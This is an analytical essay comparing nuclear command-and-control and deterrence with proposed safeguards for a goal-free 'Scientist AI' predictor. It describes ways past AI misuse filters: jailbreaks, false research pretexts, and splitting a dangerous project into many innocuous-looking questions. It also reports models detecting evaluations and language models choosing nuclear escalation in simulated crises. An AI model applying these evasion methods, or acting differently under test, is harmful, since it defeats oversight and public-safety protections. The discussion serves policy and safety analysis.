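An honest predictor could also lead well-meaning operators into disaster. A government that fears striking second may attack once it thinks an enemy strike is likely enough. If its threshold were 40 per cent and its predictor gave a 45 per cent chance, correctly given the evidence, the forecast could start a war. But better forecasts would often help prevent war, for example by showing a president that an alarm was almost certainly false. Which effect is larger would depend on how often leaders overestimate the danger, which they probably often do in a crisis.

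Publishing such a forecast could also make it come true, whether it was high or low, because each side's fear depends on the other's. In the July 2026 design, the scaffolding chooses between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. Putting the choice there is sensible, but whoever writes the rules would still be making a decision about war and peace.

### What the absence of goals buys

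The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and the total has since fallen by more than four-fifths. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. The warheads could not resist these reductions by hiding, copying themselves or persuading people that they were useful.

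South Africa gave up its entire nuclear arsenal. It had secretly built six bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them. Technicians took the weapons apart around 1990, the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the programme in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the records against the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had kept any back. They had to consider whether officials were lying to them, but the weapons themselves had no capacity to deceive.

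Inspectors of a goal-directed AI would have to consider both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to judge how they would behave outside tests. If LawZero's design works, a Predictor's answers about itself would be as honest as its answers about the weather, and it would have no reason to resist when its operators retrained it or shut it down. This is an advantage, because people could correct mistakes with the technology for as long as they were willing to.

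People are not always willing to give up a dangerous technology. Nuclear arsenals shrank mostly when the Cold War ended and their owners wanted fewer weapons, and the usable stockpile is growing again. Disarmament also leaves the knowledge of how to build the weapons, so South Africa could in principle rebuild its arsenal. The owners of a predictor might be even less willing to give it up, since they would also lose its medical and commercial uses. Shutting down one copy would also not affect copies elsewhere.

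### Does obedience raise the risk of misuse?

A machine that doesn't resist its operators is easy to switch off but also easy to abuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at every kind of intellectual work. An AGI whose goals conflict with those of its designers might take power for itself, while one that does what its designers or users want gives that power to whoever controls it. An AI that ignored its operators would be nearly useless for a complicated plot, because they couldn't rely on it to carry out the steps.

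Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is logically necessary. An AI that served everyone's interests, not just its owners', could in principle avoid both dangers. They base their case on how developers align AI in practice. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and more willing to follow instructions, but a malicious designer, or someone who stole the weights, could use the same method to train the model towards other ends.

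Most of their paper is about AI that pursues goals, but one passage is about systems that do not. A capable agent that aims to resist misuse would probably succeed, while a system without goals cannot intentionally resist anything. They conclude that less agency lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. For Scientist AI, this means any refusal has to come from the surrounding software or from people.

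Nuclear history gives this worry some support, because weapons programmes have needed thousands of skilled people who could leave, leak or refuse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not going to build a bomb. His resignation did not stop the project, but a programme could not have gone ahead if most of its staff had felt as he did. A predictor that replaced specialists in such a programme would also remove people who might object.

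But the refusals that a less agentic design gives up provide little protection at present. Researchers have got past models' safeguards by claiming to need the information for legitimate research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Making refusal robust would mean building an AI that reliably resists its operators when it judges them to be wrong, and if its judgement were bad, it would resist them when they were right. Nuclear weapons do not pose this risk, because a warhead cannot resist being dismantled.

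Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also give a reason to accept more risk of misuse in exchange for less risk of misalignment. Misuse depends heavily on social conditions, such as who has access, what they want and who is watching them. Once a sufficiently powerful AI with the goal of disempowering humanity is loose, they argue, social arrangements can do little about it. The exchange would then replace a danger that institutions might be unable to control with one that they have some experience of managing. This seems to be the best argument for a predictor without goals. Its strength depends on how much the predictor adds to the risk of misuse, which nobody has measured, and on whether the institutions work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also list measures that would probably reduce both dangers, including independent risk assessments before release, checks on who the customers are, and less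 racing between companies and between states.

### Is technology neutral?

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses the view that technology is neutral and only its users deserve praise or blame. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a version of this view in 2014, arguing that values belong to people, not to the things they make. If Pitt is right, the nuclear argument is almost trivial. The danger would come from people and not from the warhead itself, so we couldn't infer anything about safety from the warhead's lack of goals.

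The political theorist Langdon Winner disagreed in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner argued that some technologies are merely compatible with certain political arrangements, as solar panels are with local control of energy. Others require a particular arrangement, and the atom bomb is the clearest case. Because it is so lethal, any government that owns it, democratic or dictatorial, has to keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command, closed to anything that might make its use unpredictable. Winner worried that habits of secrecy and obedience could spread from the weapon's managers to the rest of society, and that democracies would have to work to contain them.

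One reply is that the requirement for a hierarchy comes from human purposes. A bomb works the same way whoever sets it off, and its owners build a hierarchy because they do not want it to go off by accident or in the wrong hands. Winner could accept that, since almost every owner has those purposes. Another reply is that the hierarchy was often weaker in practice than the argument suggests. On the submarine B-59, the use of a nuclear torpedo may have depended on a few exhausted officers. That seems to show that lacking a chain of command is dangerous for a bomb's owners, but that having a bomb does not create one.

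In 1999, Bernward Joerges raised the more general objection that what looks like the politics of an object may come from the laws around it. Winner's most famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which supposedly kept out buses and therefore poorer visitors. Joerges pointed out that the rules already barred buses from the parkways.

None of these replies makes the bomb neutral in its effects, because an object with no preferences can still make some actions easier and its owners more likely to adopt certain institutions.

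The distinction matters for Scientist AI because LawZero uses neutrality in a narrower sense, meaning that the Predictor should have no preference about which outcomes follow from its answers. Even a Predictor that was perfectly neutral in this sense would change what people can do, by making expertise easier to get for those who lack it. Its builders' choices would also matter. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the July paper that someone could choose the starting assumptions or the data to steer the system's answers towards harm, and their safety argument assumes that nobody has done so.

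By Winner's scheme, a predictor looks more like a solar panel than a bomb, since anyone with enough computing power could run one and most uses are harmless. But if some of its answers were as dangerous as a weapon, its owners would have reasons to manage it like one. Fornasiere and colleagues already say that access will need to be restricted and regulated. Martin describes the opposite danger, that surveillance needed to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI gradually spreads to other purposes. To keep a general-purpose predictor out of the wrong hands, a government would have to watch far more people than its missile silo crews.

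## Can command and control keep the operators in check?

A machine without goals is only as safe as the people who run it, so its safety depends heavily on who can stop them. For nuclear weapons, the first means of stopping them is command and control. The public record shows no nuclear detonation caused by an accident or a rogue officer. But the officials who set up these controls mostly wanted to restrain subordinates, and the controls do very little to restrain a head of government.

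### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work every time a legitimate leader gives the order, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most things that make a weapon harder to misuse also make it harder to use.

Suppose two officers look after a missile. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of being dead, ill or out of contact when an order comes, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of trying to launch without one. If either can launch alone, a legitimate order fails only 1 time in 10,000, but the risk of a rogue launch is about 2 in 10,000 a year. If both have to act together, the risk of a rogue launch falls to 1 in 100 million a year, provided they don't conspire, but a legitimate order fails about 2 times in 100. Switching from one rule to the other reduces one risk but increases the other, while better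 officers would reduce both.

Strategists call a system assertive if the leadership keeps the power to launch, and delegative if it gives that power to commanders. States have moved back and forth between the two depending on how urgently they think they would need to respond to an attack, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Narang (2020) notes that some regional nuclear powers can't risk finding their forces useless in the worst case, and may therefore change their controls as a crisis develops. A system that is assertive in peacetime can then become delegative just when false alarms are most dangerous. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

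### Keys, codes and distance

The two-person rule forbids anyone from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the crew of another bunker also has to send a matching command. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes the rule as common throughout the chain of command in nuclear-armed states. The rule works better against a single disturbed or disloyal person than against a shared mistake, since two officers who believe the same false alarm will both turn their keys.

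The first nuclear weapons had no locks. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, points out that anyone who got hold of one in the late 1940s could have detonated it. By 1960 the United States had stationed thousands of weapons in Europe, and members of Congress who toured the bases saw American bombs mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

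The lock is a permissive action link, or PAL. It interrupts the circuit that arms the warhead until somebody enters the right code. The crew doesn't hold the code, which arrives with the order to use the weapon. Later models disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and engineers placed them so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have to take it apart and rebuild it to bypass the lock.

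Some armed forces disliked these locks, because a missing code could stop a legitimate launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the US Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. Britain has no such locks on its submarine missiles and instead requires several officers on board to cooperate. If the whole crew agreed, it could fire without a code from London, which would also let it retaliate if London had been destroyed.

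A simpler safeguard is to store warheads away from their launchers, as China does with most of its arsenal, so that an officer who goes mad beside a missile has no warhead to fire. But this makes a nuclear response slower, and an attack might destroy the depots before the warheads left them. An enemy might also see trucks carrying warheads out in a crisis as preparation for a first strike.

Delegating authority, by contrast, makes nuclear weapons easier to use. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use them if an attack on the United States had begun and nobody could reach the president. This guarded against decapitation, a strike that kills the leaders before they can give an order. It also meant that several people besides the president might have had to judge, with communications down, whether the country was under nuclear attack.

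The Soviet Union dealt with the risk of decapitation by building Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. Soviet leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, and it checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the lines were down, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch command rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

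Yarynich's argument has some merit, since a system that guarantees retaliation removes one reason to launch on warning. But the system also leaves the final decision to a handful of people who have strong reason to think their country has just been destroyed.

### Four accidents

Keeping a weapon inert in a crash or fire, when nobody has tried to use it, is a separate problem from controlling its operators. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980.

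On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with more than 200 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened, and as it fell the bomb went through most of the steps that lead to detonation over a target. One low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", interrupted the sequence. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that a stray electrical short during the break-up could easily have bypassed the switch. The switch worked as intended, but a safety system that depends on its last working part is not very reassuring.

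In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its tanker aircraft above Palomares, a village on the south-east coast of Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the fields. One bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy needed about eighty days to recover it. The bomber was one of the armed planes that the Air Force kept flying around the clock so that a surprise attack on their bases would not destroy them. This effort to keep the bombs available had also created the risk of such an accident. The Air Force ended these flights in 1968, after a similar crash in Greenland.

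In September 1980, a technician servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket. It fell more than 20 metres, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded about eight hours later, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo without detonating it.

In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, loaded a B-52 with old cruise missiles that were supposed to carry dummy warheads. Six of them carried real nuclear warheads. No equipment failed, but the people who should have looked inside the missiles did not, or looked at only some of them. The plane flew to Louisiana with the six warheads under its wing, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

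The engineering prevented a nuclear explosion in all four cases, though only barely at Goldsboro. The record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because 32 accidents would often pass without a nuclear explosion even if each had a 2 per cent chance of causing one. Weapons have since become safer. From 1968, the American standard for new designs allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

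Minot seems the most instructive case for AI, which is software. People who had done the same job many times stopped checking, and for a day and a half nobody knew where six warheads were. No machine had failed, no enemy was involved, and there were enough rules. An AI company that lost track of a copy of its model for 36 hours might never get it back.

### The order from the top

All of these devices are meant to keep a subordinate from using a weapon without authorization. They do not stop a lawful order, since a PAL unlocks for anyone who has the code and the code comes with the order.

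In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This authority rests mostly on policy and tradition, and Knight-Boyle traces it to an attempt to prevent the weapons' use. President Truman did not personally order the bombing of Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as noninterference. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo that the next bomb must not be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

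Truman kept this power in peacetime because he did not want, he said in 1948, "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that September. Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on the armed forces, when the weapons had no locks and keeping them in civilian hands was about the only safeguard. Knight-Boyle observes that the usual justification is now nearly the reverse: that one person can order a nuclear strike quickly enough. Kennedy admitted in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make this decision: "History had given him this power."

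A military aide with a briefcase of war plans stays close to the US president. To order a nuclear strike, the president chooses an option in a call with military commanders and uses codes on a card to confirm who is giving the order. Staff turn the choice into a brief coded message, and missiles could leave their silos a few minutes later. The commanders can advise the president but not veto the order. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this could be called the maximum of civilian control, and considers why it is still precarious.

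Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the system discourages them from dwelling on whether an order is legal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually forced him out. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told senators that an officer could decline an unlawful order. When one of them asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

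Allies have tried to get a say in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise that the United States would consult Britain before using atomic weapons. Truman refused, saying only that he hoped the need would never arise and that he wanted to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain told NATO that they would consult the other members "if time permits". Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons, and in a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with that authority. The Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed it in 2024.

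Russia's published doctrine also leaves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have briefcases of their own, and some analysts think at least one of them has to take part before an order is valid, though outsiders can't confirm that. In China, according to AI Frontiers, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. That is as concentrated as the American arrangement on paper, but storing warheads away from missiles would probably have slowed a Chinese leader down. That protection shrinks with every warhead China mounts on a missile in peacetime.

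Requiring a second signature at the top would make a launch order more likely to fail, as requiring two officers does. If a president and, say, the Speaker of the House each had a 95 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes, an order that needed both would fail about one time in ten. A government that plans to launch on warning will not accept that failure rate, but one that plans to ride out an attack and retaliate hours later could accept it fairly easily. The lack of a check on the president therefore results partly from a choice to be able to launch quickly, and a government could choose differently.

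### What the United States and China have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never jointly said this before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

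The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is vaguer than the Lima statement but wider, since the Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because it also describes an officer who approves a machine's recommendations one after another, with a few seconds for each. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

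At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985 and that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

AI Frontiers argues that the Lima promise was easy to make because no leader would consider handing over such a decision. That is probably right, and tests so far give leaders little reason to change their minds. In a King's College London study that AI Frontiers describes, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice crisis questions to eight models, which chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use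 in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Given each prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the prompts.

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said in some form that humans will stay in control. Jensen and colleagues add that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the human. The promises also don't restrict what the human may decide. Keeping a human in control helps when the operator is someone like Stanislav Petrov, who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, but it doesn't protect against an operator who is the source of the danger.

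### The same devices on a predictor

Most nuclear safeguards have a rough counterpart for a scientific AI.

| Nuclear safeguard | Counterpart for a scientific AI |
|---|---|
| Screening of everyone who works with the weapons | Identity checks on users, vetting of staff |
| Warheads kept apart from missiles | Model weights on isolated machines, so that users receive only answers |
| PAL | Encrypted weights that run only on hardware with the right key |
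| Two-person rule | Two people to approve a sensitive query, a change to the filters or a copy of the weights |
| Inventories and seals | A log of every query and every copy |
| None | A filter that refuses some questions |

AI companies already use several of these measures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies its customers' identities and trains its model to refuse harmful requests. One classifier screens each question and another screens the answer, and both log whatever they block. Repeat offenders lose their accounts, and in serious cases a human reviews the record and informs the police. The developer also pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and fixes the holes every 24 hours.

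Their main contribution is a way to measure whether this is enough. The developer hires testers to get harmful answers out of the system and records how long they take. It then compares that time with the time the answers would save someone trying to do harm.

Suppose a project needs 40 dangerous answers, and each would save a novice 20 hours of other work, or 800 hours in total. If getting past the safeguards takes 5 hours per answer, the novice still saves 600 hours. If it takes 25 hours, asking the AI is slower than doing without it. The worst case for the developer is a universal jailbreak, which works on every question. If one took 300 hours to find and no time to use, the novice who found it would save 500 hours, and anyone who only read about it would save all 800.

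LawZero thinks its design would need less than this. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a safe public version could rely on two rules. First, users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form that the training data reserves for known information. They could ask whether something is true, but could not have the system continue a text as a particular person would write it, because that would let them borrow the person's goals and know-how. Second, users could not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in their place. A second copy of the system would estimate how likely each answer was to cause harm and block the riskiest.

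One use that Fornasiere and colleagues propose for their system is judging whether a policy would cut carbon emissions, which depends on how companies and drivers react to it. If the ban on questions about agents covers this question, it also covers much of economics and public health. If it doesn't, somebody has to decide which questions about human behaviour are acceptable, and a poisoner can learn to phrase questions like the acceptable ones.

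One could also try to put the lock inside the model. Hatz reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in part to see whether rivals could share "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding concluded that the answer depends on how complicated the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Advising a rival to put coded locks on its bombs reveals almost nothing, but helping it build a sophisticated lock into a warhead means discussing how the warhead works, which could expose either side's secrets. A lock for AI would probably be complicated, since it would have to work with the chips, the encryption and perhaps the model itself, which American and Chinese companies least want each other to see.

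### Unlocked all day

A nuclear weapon normally stays locked. The United States and the Soviet Union kept crews beside their missiles for decades, and no crew ever received a genuine order to fire at an enemy. A launch order would be so unusual that everyone in the chain of command would stop and pay attention. A scientific AI, by contrast, would answer questions all day, and its weights would be decrypted the whole time, at least inside the chips running them.

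This makes the two-person rule hard to transfer. Suppose a public predictor answers 100 million questions a day, ten of them from people trying to build a weapon. Its filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1 harmless question in 1,000. The filter would stop about 100,000 questions a day, nine or ten of them dangerous. If two reviewers spent ten minutes on each, the company would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. They would see a real threat so rarely that they would soon start skipping checks, as the crews at Minot did. The filter would also miss a dangerous question about every other day.

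A better filter would help, but many dangerous questions do not look dangerous. An order to launch a missile is unmistakable, but a vaccine factory, a hospital or a terrorist could ask how a virus survives drying, and the true answer is the same for all three.

Splitting a project into small questions makes this worse. Suppose the second copy blocks any answer that raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one in a million. Fifty answers that together raise it by one in 100,000 would raise it by an average of one in five million each, so all fifty could pass even though their total is ten times the limit. To catch this, the system would have to judge a user's whole history, which requires reliable identities and long records of what scientists are working on. Even then, several people could divide the questions among themselves. A user who finds one route blocked and another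 open also learns which one the system rates as more dangerous.

A copy of the Predictor used to check the Predictor also shares its blind spots, much as two warning sensors can fail together if they depend on the same computer. If the system lacks evidence that a new compound is toxic, so does its copy, and both will rate a question about the compound as harmless. LawZero's theorem implies that the system is unlikely to consistently understate dangers it has evidence of. It gives no such assurance about dangers the system lacks evidence of, and there may be many of these in new areas of science.

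The AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect. Nuclear commanders face the always/never dilemma because they may have only minutes to respond, whereas a chemist who asks a borderline question can usually wait until next week. A laboratory could therefore hold back the most sensitive answers until two specialists had reviewed each one, with little harm beyond frustrating some researchers. The exception is LawZero's plan to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents, where it must answer as fast as the agents act. Commercial pressure also discourages this caution, since users who are often refused may switch to a competitor with looser rules.

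A filter can also block a request, whereas a bomb can't block its own use. The filter would block a professor as readily as a teenager, it doesn't get tired, and it has no career at stake, as Major Hering did. But it protects only the copies that run behind it. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without a filter, and what happens once copies have spread is a question for nonproliferation. A warhead's lock is built into the warhead, so a thief has to defeat it to use the bomb, but an AI's filter is a separate program that a thief can leave behind.

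### The people who hold the keys

The same goes for the owners. Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer keeps the safeguards in place. Their method also requires a version of the model that has no safeguards and answers every request, so that the developer can measure what the safeguards achieve. LawZero would have an unfiltered Predictor simply because the filter needs a model to act on. Some executives, engineers or officials will therefore be able to ask the strongest version of the system anything, or order somebody else to do it. Clymer and colleagues' argument is about novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and they don't offer it as a protection against the company or a government.

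Logs and two-person rules would restrain an engineer who wanted to do this alone. They would do less to restrain a chief executive who could have the logs switched off or replace the second person with someone more compliant. Stricter control of the staff might even strengthen the people at the top, because fewer employees would be able to see what was happening, leak it or refuse. In the nuclear case, the locks and codes that stopped Truman's lieutenant colonel from using the bomb on his own also made the president's order more certain to be carried out.

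Presidents at least face elections, courts and impeachment, though these all work far more slowly than a missile. The head of a private company answers mainly to its directors and shareholders, who may want what the head wants. An outside check seems more feasible here than in the nuclear case because nobody needs unfiltered answers within ten minutes. The company could split the key to the unfiltered model with a regulator or a court, so that neither could use it alone, and a delay of some days would slow science very little.

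The government that appoints the regulator could still get around this control. If it wanted the answers for its own weapons programme, it could sign for both sides or pass a law exempting itself. Truman's successors kept their freedom to act alone by promising to consult allies if time permitted. A government that wanted to ask a predictor about weapons could add a similar exception for national security.

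## Can deterrence restrain the operators?

Locks and codes do little to stop whoever is at the top of a chain of command, so the main check on a head of government has been fear of retaliation by another government. Deterrence has to work on the operator, because a warhead has nothing to lose and neither would an AI without goals.

### When a threat works

An operator who weighs gains against costs will hold back if

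p × C > G

where *p* is the chance that somebody identifies and punishes the operator, *C* is how much the punishment would hurt, and *G* is what the operator expects to gain. A driver who could save £5 by not paying for parking, and who risks a £60 fine, should pay if the chance of meeting an inspector is above 1 in 12.

All three numbers are the operator's own estimates, so a threat deters only people who know about it and believe it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its system for guaranteeing retaliation, secret throughout the Cold War. The system therefore can't have made an American president more cautious, though it may have calmed Soviet leaders.

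Governments can also make an attack less likely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe it as an alternative to threatening unacceptable consequences. If *s* is the chance that the attack works, the expected gain shrinks to *s* × *G*, and a weaker threat is enough to deter it.

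*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence needs an adversary who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course. A powerful AI outside human control might not respond to threats in that way. But a predictor without goals belongs to a person or an organisation, so a threat can at least reach somebody who might care about it.

### Second strike and mutual destruction

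A nuclear threat does not deter an enemy who can destroy the weapons first. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1959 that a country therefore needed a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Bombers on a few well-known airfields might not survive to retaliate, but submarines that nobody can find would. American missile submarines began patrolling in 1960, and Britain and France each keep at least one of their own at sea at all times.

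*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from mounting the attack itself. Suppose a leader counts retaliation as a loss of 100 and the attack itself as a loss of 1. With a 90 per cent chance of success, any prize worth more than about 12 would justify attacking. With a 50 per cent chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 102. With a 10 per cent chance, it would have to be worth more than 910, which is more than almost anything a leader could win in a war.

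If each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a surprise attack. Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, added the word "mutual", giving the acronym MAD. Under MAD, defending your own cities looks aggressive, because a country that could stop most incoming missiles might risk attacking first. Fujimoto and Benz trace the arms control agreements of the Cold War to instabilities of this kind, which arose as each side built better defences and put several warheads on each missile. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, both governments agreed to keep their missile defences small, deliberately leaving their own people exposed. The United States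 withdrew in 2002.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

The threat of a second strike protects a country from destruction, but does less to protect anything it values less than survival. If Soviet tanks had rolled into West Berlin, an American president who answered with all-out nuclear war would have invited the destruction of American cities, and both sides knew it. President Charles de Gaulle of France asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

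Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that leaders who can't credibly threaten to start a war can still make a "threat that leaves something to chance". They can take steps after which a war might start whether they want it or not, such as putting bombers in the air, blockading an island or stationing soldiers where the enemy would have to kill them to advance. The other side then has to decide whether the dispute is worth the danger.

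Suppose an aggressor values a disputed city at 5, the defender values it at 15, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The defender can't credibly threaten certain war, because carrying out the threat would mean losing 1,000 to save 15. But a move that creates a 1 per cent chance of war gives each side an expected loss of 10. That is more than the city is worth to the aggressor and less than it is worth to the defender, so the aggressor should back down. If the aggressor underestimates how much the defender values the city, both may keep raising the risk.

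This method works because it is dangerous. If both governments had perfect control over their forces, a blockade or an alert would frighten nobody. Kennedy ordered both during the Cuban missile crisis, and later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. The American destroyers that dropped practice depth charges around the submarine B-59 were enforcing that blockade. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen to fight over the submarine, and Schelling's threat relies on incidents like that. Governments therefore have a reason not to make crises completely safe, since a safe crisis would give them no leverage.

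*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated crises between language models, gives a small reason to doubt that such threats work. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and more often escalated in return. One model, GPT-5.2, had shown so much restraint that its opponents pressed harder, predicting that it would not respond. This is weak evidence about presidents, because simulated leaders have no families or cities to lose, but it is relevant to any president who asks such a model for advice.

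### Has deterrence kept the peace?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the nuclear-armed states have never fought an all-out war with each other. Defenders of deterrence regard this as its great achievement, but when an attack never happens, there is no evidence of why. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who say that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the winners' relative contentment with the result, would have prevented a third even without nuclear weapons.

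Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear deterrence prevents war. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to go to war. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller redid the analysis in 2015 and noted that his results implied a 2.7-million-fold difference, which is hard to believe. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and war is rare between any two states, so the answer depends on how researchers treat one or two conflicts.

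Deterrence has not prevented all limited attacks on nuclear states. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it probably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In both cases the attackers seem to have judged, correctly, that the other side would not use nuclear weapons over what was at stake.

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether more nuclear states would make the world safer. Waltz argued in 1981 that "more may be better". He reasoned that leaders often convince themselves they will win a conventional war with few losses, but nobody can believe that about a nuclear war. A small arsenal would be enough to deter an attacker, who could never be sure of destroying all of it. He also expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons, because their survival would depend on it.

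Sagan replied that Waltz treated each government as a single careful person, when military organisations handle the weapons. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and may favour attacking a rival before it catches up, as some American generals did in the 1950s. They may also neglect to protect their forces, which weakens the second strike that Waltz relied on. Sagan also cited his evidence on accidents from the American record. Waltz thought that *C* in the deterrence condition was so large that errors in *p* hardly mattered, but Sagan doubted that anyone in these organisations was calculating whether the condition held.

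India and Pakistan are the best test of the argument, because they share a border, have fought several wars, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers had crossed into Indian-controlled territory near Kargil, and roughly a thousand soldiers died. Waltz thought Kargil supported his theory because the fighting stayed local, but the theory gives little reason to expect a nuclear-armed state to start the conflict.

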